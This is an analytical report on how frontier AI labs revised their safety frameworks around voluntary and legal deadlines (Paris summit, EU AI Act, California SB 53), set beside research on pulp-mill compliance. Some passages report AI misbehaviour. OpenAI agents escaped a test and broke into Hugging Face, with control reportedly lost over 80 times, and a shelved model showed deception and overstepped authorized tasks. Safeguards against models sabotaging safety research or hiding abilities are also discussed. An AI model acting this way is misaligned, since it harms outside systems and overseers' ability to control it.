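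Labs can reduce the work by using one analysis for several purposes. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain information broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice require. But Anthropic handles legal requirements that differ from its own policy in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework for the same laws. Lawyers may be able to do more of the writing when the documents are separate, but safety engineers still have to check that the technical statements are true.

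Some slow work has continued without any legal date. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, although no law requires that level of protection. A lab could measure how much legal dates displace slow work by comparing how its safety teams spent their time in the months before and after an effective date. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

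## What did frontier labs do as each date arrived?

Seven companies published their first safety framework in the two weeks around the February 2025 Paris summit, which had no legal force. None of the three legal dates since then produced a similar burst. The largest labs already had frameworks by then, and they signed a code, adapted an existing document or wrote a separate one for the law.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, is the fullest record of these documents. It lists every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have one, with each company's account of its changes. The publication dates in the tables come from this list.

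### The Paris summit, February 2025

| Developer | First framework | Days from 10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 510 before |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 420 before |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 269 before |
| Naver (South Korea) | 17 June 2024 | 238 before |
| Magic (United States) | 2 July 2024 | 223 before |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 7 before |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 6 February 2025 | 4 before |
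| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 2 before |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 1 before |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | On the day |
| Cohere (Canada) | 11 February 2025 | 1 after |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | 7 after |

The first three labs published their frameworks before companies made the Seoul pledge on 21 May 2024, so the pledge could not have prompted them. It probably did prompt most of the seven frameworks published in February 2025. Google DeepMind also released the second version of its framework that month, six days before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies made the pledge in Seoul, so at least four of them never published a framework that qualified for Zhu's list.

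xAI published only a draft on the opening day and a second draft ten days later. Zhu found only one material change in the second draft, and it weakened the framework. The final version came out on 20 August, 191 days after the summit opened. Meta met the date, but by 28 March it had replaced its framework with a narrower one under the same version number, which no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

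A voluntary deadline can therefore get companies to publish, at least when the work takes only weeks and everyone can see who hasn't published. But a company can also meet the deadline with only a draft, or change the text once people stop paying attention.

### The EU duties, 2 August 2025

When the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, labs' most visible choice was whether to sign the Code of Practice. The table shows the companies' announcements, the Commission's list of signatories, and the frameworks that came out soon afterwards.

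| Company | Action | Date in 2025 | Days from 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Said it would sign the whole Code | 11 July | 22 before |
| Meta | Refused to sign | 18 July | 15 before |
| Anthropic | Said it would sign the whole Code | 21 July | 12 before |
| Google | Said it would sign the whole Code | 30 July | 3 before |
| xAI | Said it would sign only the safety and security chapter | 31 July | 2 before |
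| Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral | On the list as signatories of the whole Code | 1 August | 1 before |
| xAI | Published its final framework | 20 August | 18 after |
| Google DeepMind | Published version 3.0 of its framework | 22 September | 51 after |

Meta did not sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so it had to show in another way that it complied with the AI Act. xAI had to do the same for transparency and copyright. Signing was weak evidence of readiness, since the AI Office had promised signatories leniency for the first year.

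No company on Zhu's list published a new version of its framework in the 79 days before 2 August. Labs probably prepared more than the public record shows, however, because the Code requires signatories to send their frameworks to the AI Office, and the public does not see those submissions.

xAI's August version was no simple tightening of its drafts. It weakened or removed 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7. One of the weakened commitments concerned outside testers, whom xAI had promised to use to check its safeguards.

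### SB 53, 1 January 2026

SB 53 required large developers to have a published framework from January 1, 2026. The table shows the latest document each of seven labs had published by that date and the next one the lab published.

| Lab | Latest document on 1 January 2026 | Days before | Next document | Days after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 December 2025 | 2 | 30 June 2026 | 180 |
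| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025 | 13 | 24 February 2026 | 54 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, 22 September 2025 | 101 | 17 April 2026 | 106 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | 261 | 28 May 2026 | 147 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 9 February 2025 | 326 | None listed | – |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 8 February 2025 | 327 | February 2026 | About 31 |
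| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 3 February 2025 | 332 | 7 April 2026 | 96 |

Only Anthropic and xAI published something new in the 94 days between the governor's signing of SB 53 and its effective date. In its compliance framework, which is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found the wording almost identical to SB 53's. On 4 December, Anthropic also completed a policy for reporting breaches of the RSP, a subject close to SB 53's whistleblower rules.

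xAI renamed its "Risk Management Framework" using SB 53's term for the document. The revision was small but mostly added to what xAI had promised, with five new commitments, three stronger ones and one weaker. The company did this without having endorsed the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded no public stance by xAI on SB 53. It also described Meta as a lobbyist against California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and a supporter of federal rules that would override state ones. Meta updated its framework more than three months after the date.

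SB 53 does not require developers to write a new framework, so an existing one could have satisfied the law. OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, but published it 147 days after the law took effect. Until then, the only OpenAI framework on Zhu's list was the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which predates SB 53's passage. The list might lack a separate legal page that OpenAI posted in the meantime. In February, the company said it was confident it complied.

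Microsoft's safety framework shows how a legal requirement can lower a voluntary standard. In the first version, the company promised to discuss improvements to the document every six months. In the February 2026 version, it reduced this to at least once every twelve months, the minimum review frequency under both SB 53 and the EU Code. The company described the change in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

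### EU enforcement, 2 August 2026

More documents came out in the months before the Commission gained its power to fine.

| Lab | Document | Date in 2026 | Days before 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 7 April | 117 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April | 107 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May | 66 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework 1.2 | 8 June | 55 |
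| xAI | Revised Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June | 33 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July | 25 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework 2 | 24 July | 9 |

OpenAI's document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that the EU Code requires. It came out almost five months after SB 53 took effect and two months before EU enforcement, which suggests that OpenAI wrote it mainly for the EU. The much larger fines in Europe fit that explanation too. But the company may have wanted one document for both laws and taken that long to write it.

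xAI's June revision also used European vocabulary. The December version had a numerical condition for releasing a model, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. The June version instead promised to apply acceptance criteria to each "systemic risk", the AI Act's term. The new text may match the EU's requirements better, but an outsider can check a number on a public test more easily than a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

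The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office assumed that providers had already checked whether their models count as general-purpose or as having systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to meet all three of its chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

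Mätzler, whose firm represents providers and benefits from demand for compliance help, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The labs' answers to the requests may reveal more about their preparation than anything they have published, but the answers go to the AI Office and not to the public. A lab that had put off its paperwork until fines became possible had only three more weeks before the requests arrived.

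### Do revisions cluster before legal dates?

If legal dates drove when companies published, new versions should cluster in the weeks before those dates. Zhu's list contains 16 new versions of safety frameworks and five versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents published between 1 March 2025 and 31 August 2026. The table compares the number published in the weeks before the three legal dates with the number expected if companies had published evenly over those 549 days.

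| Period before each date | Share of all days | Expected documents | Actual documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 3.4 | 5 |
| 60 days | 33% | 6.9 | 7 |
| 90 days | 49% | 10.3 | 10 |

The 21 documents show no sign of clustering in the 60- or 90-day windows, and the excess in the 30-day window is fewer than two documents. Anthropic published 11 of the 21, so the result depends heavily on one company's habits.

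A larger share of compliance documents than of voluntary frameworks came out near a legal date. Three of the five compliance documents came out within 60 days of one, compared with the 1.6 expected if releases were spread evenly, and OpenAI's missed that window by six days. Four of the 16 voluntary frameworks came out within the window, slightly fewer than the expected 5.2. Companies may time legal documents to legal dates and revise their own policies for other reasons, but five compliance documents are too few to be sure.

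The 60 days before the summer 2025 date contained no documents, compared with two before SB 53 took effect and five before EU enforcement began. Labs may respond more to the prospect of fines than to the start of a duty. They could also have been revising documents more often in general by 2026, since Anthropic alone issued five versions of the RSP between February and July.

Companies published eight frameworks in the 15 days from 3 to 17 February 2025, about 14 times the average rate of the later period. Most of these companies had no framework before then. A legal date that applied to labs without a framework might have produced a similar rush.

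### What the revisions changed

Zhu also compared successive versions line by line. The study covers 710 entries from twelve revisions by seven developers. Each entry is either a commitment traced from one version to the next or a new commitment. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope or threshold, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a test result.

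The last column shows the share of material changes that a reader could not properly identify from the company's own account. xAI published no account of any revision.

| Revision | Date of new version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI first to second draft | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
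| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI draft to final | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI August to December | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
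| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI December to June | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Meta, for example, used to promise not to release a model rated "high" risk, but now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level by AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. It removed the factor of two and the years when it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

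The 75% figure excludes the 173 commitments that companies added. With these included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Neither figure measures whether a framework became safer overall, since one important commitment can matter more than several minor ones. Zhu also counts a change as a weakening when the commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

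Companies explained less than half of the changes they made to their commitments. Zhu found that for 252 of 392 changes (64%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), someone who read only the company's account would not learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. In 134 of these cases, the account mentioned the right kind of commitment, for instance by stating that procedural promises had changed, but did not specify which ones or how. It gave no hint of the other 118, which were 30% of all changes.

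Some of the hidden changes were important. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The next version of the document left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

Companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If vague mentions count as disclosure, those rates fall to 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about equally likely to mention either kind of change, but they were more often precise about strengthenings. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write a changelog may simply describe the new features they worked on.

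### Did SB 53 make companies more open about changes?

Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in the three documented revisions published before SB 53's duty to justify material changes took effect. That share was 67% for the five published afterwards.

The comparison cannot show that SB 53 made companies more secretive, or that it had no effect. The seven-point gap could easily be chance even if every change were independent, and changes within one revision are not. The mix of companies also differs, because Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later period. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

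The rates also leave out Anthropic's best-documented revisions. It published marked-up copies showing every edit for its four RSP updates between April and July 2026, and for one in 2025. Zhu traced one of the 2026 updates in full and found that its marked-up copy showed all five material changes. Including such updates would lower the later figure.

Weakenings made up 78% of material changes to existing commitments before SB 53 took effect and 72% afterwards. If additions are also counted, the share of weakenings fell from 57% to 41%. Almost half of the later additions come from Meta's framework alone, so this drop is weak evidence that the law encouraged companies to promise more. SB 53 probably did not start the weakening, since companies were already weakening their commitments when these were voluntary.

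xAI's June 2026 revision raises a more direct question about compliance. It made 44 material changes six months after SB 53 took effect, and Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation. The study defines a material change for each commitment, whereas the law refers to the framework as a whole, but it would be hard to argue that 44 changes together were immaterial. If xAI did not publish a justification elsewhere within 30 days, it probably broke the law.

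Language models did much of the coding for the study, which makes some of the numbers less certain. A Claude model first coded all 710 entries. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of them and later reviewed the entries on which repeated runs disagreed. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. No second person coded anything independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

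The models agreed closely with the final codes on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on whether the company had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even a tentative conclusion. In that sample, the two models put the unidentified share at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. After the review of disputed entries, the stricter measure fell only from 67% to 64%, while the share of changes with no mention at all fell from 53% to 30%. The finding on the direction of the changes is therefore more reliable than the finding on whether companies announced them.

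### Did practice change, or only documents?

The compliance documents mostly describe work that labs had already organized under their own policies. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation for managing serious risks and says its new compliance document applies relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties. Anthropic also seems to make decisions in its voluntary policy, the RSP, and then record them in its legal compliance framework. It published version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026 and revised the compliance framework six days later. In July, it revised the compliance framework 16 days after the RSP, and the changelog lists alignment with the RSP as a reason.

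Manipulation is an exception because the law called for something the labs did not yet have. The EU Code treats harmful manipulation as one of four main systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three, but its method for manipulation is in the "early stages" and the risk tier is exploratory. Anthropic added "nascent" risk tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, seven months after the EU duties began.

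Both labs published a heading for this risk before they had a finished method for testing it. Publishing the heading could still lead to real work, since the AI Office can easily ask about a gap it can see. OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a released model addresses many of these risks better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on who uses the model and at what scale, but it also gives OpenAI a convenient excuse for not having a test.

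SB 53 is more likely to have changed how labs report incidents, because it set reporting deadlines that no lab had to meet before. OpenAI describes a response plan under which staff classify each incident, investigate it and check whether the law requires a report. The document doesn't date the plan, so most of it may predate the law. Evidence that staff had practiced using the plan, or had reported an incident on time, would show more than the description does.

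A legal document can also replace a specific promise with a vaguer one. Until February 2026, Anthropic's RSP promised independent checks of its security, including a sample-based audit of whether controls worked and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped these promises. The closest remaining text is in the compliance framework, which states that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not link this change to the framework. The audits may have continued unchanged, but outsiders have less detail to check them against.

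### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a lab had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

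OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It said the model had completed the full testing process and shown no such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

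The Midas Project disputed both parts of this defense. It argued that OpenAI could not rule out the autonomy in question, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

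The second argument is stronger. Experts could disagree on the technical question of whether the model had long-range autonomy, but a company can revise its framework at any time before a launch, and SB 53 provides a procedure for doing so. A promise constrains a lab very little if the lab can settle what the promise means in the same report that announces the product.

Nolan reported that California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or fine over the release appears to have become public since.

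A similar dispute today would involve a different document, because in May 2026 OpenAI made the Frontier Governance Framework its official document under SB 53. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own practices, which are sometimes stricter. In the new document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards that suit a model's capabilities and how it is released. A watchdog would find it harder to prove that OpenAI had broken such a promise. OpenAI could still be liable for a false statement about its safety practices, but separating the two documents may have left California with fewer detailed commitments to enforce.

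### Other enforcement in California

California does not seem to have publicly penalized anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His office's active case at the time concerned sexualized images that xAI's chatbot had made of people without their consent, a kind of risk SB 53 does not cover. By late September, Bonta was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

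The closest case began after OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. California opened a formal investigation in August. It served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta sued in mid-November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of the case.

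The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it monitored its tests. It also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's framework, published less than two months before the attack, describes continuous monitoring as part of its security.

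In its complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is accurate, ten months of mandatory transparency had not given California the records it needed to learn how OpenAI ran its tests.

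## When do labs do more than the law requires?

Some companies do more than the law requires because their customers will pay for it. Others want a margin of safety, so that an accident or a bad month doesn't put them in breach. A company may also hope to shape the next law or make it unnecessary, or it may fear what neighbors, journalists and campaigners will do if it stops at the legal minimum. Pulp and paper mills are useful for studying these motives because each mill's permit limits its pollution, and researchers can see how far below the limit it stays.

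### Pulp mills under public pressure

In *Social License and Environment Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They could compare pollution with legal limits at nine of the North American mills. In 1998 and 1999, those nine discharged, on average, 38% of the oxygen-depleting waste and 36% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. For oxygen-depleting waste, the figures ranged from 18% to 85%.

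Mills found it hard to win customers with "greener" pulp, so sales explain little of why they went beyond the law. Managers talked instead about a "social license", meaning that the people around a mill had to be willing to put up with it. One company spent $13 million on odor controls that no law required. It had been getting 300 to 350 complaints a year, but only about 50 so far in the year of the interview.

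Some mills also acted long before a legal deadline. In 1991 British Columbia ordered its pulp mills to stop discharging chlorinated organic compounds, the group that includes dioxins, by December 2002. The worst mill discharged 6 kilograms per ton that year. By 1998, no mill discharged more than about 0.7 kilograms per ton. The deadline was probably not the only reason, because Greenpeace was organizing a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany and some customers were demanding chlorine-free pulp.

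Gunningham and colleagues could not measure how much social pressure each mill faced, so their evidence on motives comes mostly from what managers told them. They also chose some mills for their good or bad reputations instead of at random. Pressure does not always work, as managers at one mill talked only briefly with very active local opponents before breaking off contact.

The law still mattered at these mills because activists used legal compliance to judge a company's good faith. British Columbia published a list of major violations, and one manager found public pressure more demanding than the agencies. SB 53's publication requirements could put similar public pressure on labs, even if California rarely imposes a fine.

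### What a fine does to other companies

A fine on one company can also lead others to pollute less. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 large American pulp and paper mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. In an average month, about 1% of them broke a limit. The states issued 39 fines, roughly one for every 15 months of violation, and the average fine was about $32,700.

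In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state discharged about 6% less oxygen-depleting waste and about 8% less suspended solids. Even mills far below their limits cut their pollution, though mills closer to their limits generally cut it more. A simpler comparison of the years before and after each fine gave reductions of 5.2% and 9.6%.

A mill below its limit has a reason to react because it cannot fully control its discharges. For example, the bacteria that treat its waste are sensitive to temperature. Suppose a mill aims for 80% of its limit, and its monthly discharges are normally distributed around that target with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It will exceed the limit in about 2.3% of months. Aiming for 70% reduces this to about 0.1%.

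Suppose also that a punished violation costs the mill $100,000 in total, that regulators punish one violation in ten, and that the extra treatment costs $400 a month. The lower aim then saves an expected $210 or so a month, so the extra treatment isn't worthwhile. After seeing a fine elsewhere, the manager may think regulators will punish three violations in ten. The expected saving then rises to about $640, which is more than the treatment costs.

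Mills whose oxygen-depleting waste varied unpredictably near the limit responded more strongly to fines, as this explanation predicts, but mills with similar variation in suspended solids did not. Shimshack and Ward think solids may have fallen partly because the treatment for oxygen-depleting waste also removes them. They do not explain why mills were already so far below their limits, so fear of fines accounts for changes in that margin but not for most of it.

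### Do AI labs have the same motives?

Apart from the law, labs have a reason to keep a safety margin because they often cannot tell how dangerous a model is. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not prove that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases despite the uncertainty.

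Competition for staff may matter more to labs than competition for customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". He gives no figures, and he is describing the success of his own strategy.

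Anthropic says its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and that the ideas behind these policies helped inform SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. A lab whose policies help shape a law can expect to comply with it more easily than its rivals can.

California does not seem to have penalized anyone under SB 53, so the effect of fines is untested. A first fine could affect every large lab, since there are few of them and they watch each other closely. But unlike a pulp mill, which cannot write its own permit, a lab writes the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. After seeing a rival fined, a lab could widen its safety margin by improving its safeguards, or it could promise less.

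### A voluntary policy beside a legal one

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate compliance framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company wants its voluntary policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, without growing to cover every legal obligation. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds.

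The best argument for two documents is that a lab will set itself harder goals if it cannot be fined for missing them. For example, Anthropic postponed the target date for its secure research environment. If that date had been a commitment in its SB 53 framework, missing it could have broken the law, and a cautious lawyer would have advised the company to choose a later date or none. Similarly, if regulators lowered each pulp mill's pollution limit to whatever it had achieved the year before, managers would have a reason not to reduce pollution as much as they could.

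The argument against keeping a strict voluntary policy separate from the legal document is that regulators can enforce only the legal document, which is less demanding. A lab can earn public credit for the voluntary policy and later weaken it without breaking the law. It can also move a specific promise out of the legal document, as OpenAI may in effect have done in May 2026 when it replaced its Preparedness Framework as its official SB 53 document.

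California's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. The case may show whether the state can enforce voluntary promises under other laws. If it can, putting promises in a separate voluntary document will protect labs less from lawsuits. Labs might then make fewer voluntary promises, which supporters of separate documents want to avoid.

Having a legal document and a separate voluntary policy seems reasonable as long as the legal one is specific enough for an outsider to check. OpenAI's promise of "appropriate" safeguards is too vague for that. It is harder to know whether a voluntary policy will stay strict when it becomes expensive to follow, and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy is the clearest test so far.

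### Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. But Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

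Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Current protections against misuse and theft (ASL-3) | Commitment | Commitment |
| Security against leading state hackers (about RAND's SL4) | Commitment for more capable models | Recommendation for the industry |
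| Pausing when safeguards are inadequate | Implied commitment, with an exception for competition | Commitment only in certain competitive situations |
| Models that can automate AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, starting with models that can replace an entry-level researcher | Recommendation for the industry to make a "strong argument", at a higher threshold |
| Overall risk from the company's models | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months, including some internal models |

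Anthropic added voluntary safety goals with target dates. It also promised outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

The remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and it is clear that no rival will have one soon, Anthropic will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. If a rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay. None of these commitments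 covers a close race in which one rival has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. It found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Finally, a single company might be unable to meet the security requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

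All three stem from the worry that a lab that pauses alone may leave the lead to a less careful one. Williams and Freund agree that this problem is real, but add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

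Critics of Anthropic's rewritten policy argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They say other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They also argue that if regulation is the only solution to the competitive problem, Anthropic should have campaigned harder for it. Some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the old commitment was firmer than it was.

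Another weakness of the "strong argument" standard, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for independent third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, but no such system exists yet. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, according to its log of policy updates (2026).

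Little evidence suggests that SB 53 caused the rewrite, although it came only 54 days after the law took effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, has written that he began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the bill. Anthropic attributes the change to the lack of stronger regulation. It kept the protections it had found manageable and turned the most burdensome ones into recommendations. Gunningham and colleagues saw a similar pattern at pulp mills, which went beyond the law under public pressure but only as far as their owners and markets would accept.

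### What prompted the major decisions of 2026?

Later that year, both companies slowed some of their own work. The table lists the main decisions and the nearest legal date.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | Reason | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewrites its RSP | 24 February | Rivals and governments had not matched its standards | 54 days after SB 53 took effect |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | August | Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems | Within weeks of the start of EU enforcement |
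| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | 57 days after EU enforcement began |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and pauses general releases | Announced 30 November | To improve safety and security | 32 days before laws in New York and Illinois |

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller work continued. The pause did not cover research or customer products.

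A Business Insider writer quoted by The Next Web doubted OpenAI's motives, arguing that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee thought the incidents were a real warning, but that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down voluntarily.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a lab giving up a launch. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

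Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The decision did not follow a particular incident. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that labs should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

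Public pressure may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to think the delay would seriously harm the company. But a single day's trading is weak evidence, especially less than two weeks after a stock market debut.

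Anthropic's delay of one training run may do little to slow AI development, because the company did not stop its other research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate does not measure the safety benefit, and six weeks of security work before a model exists could still make that model much harder to steal.

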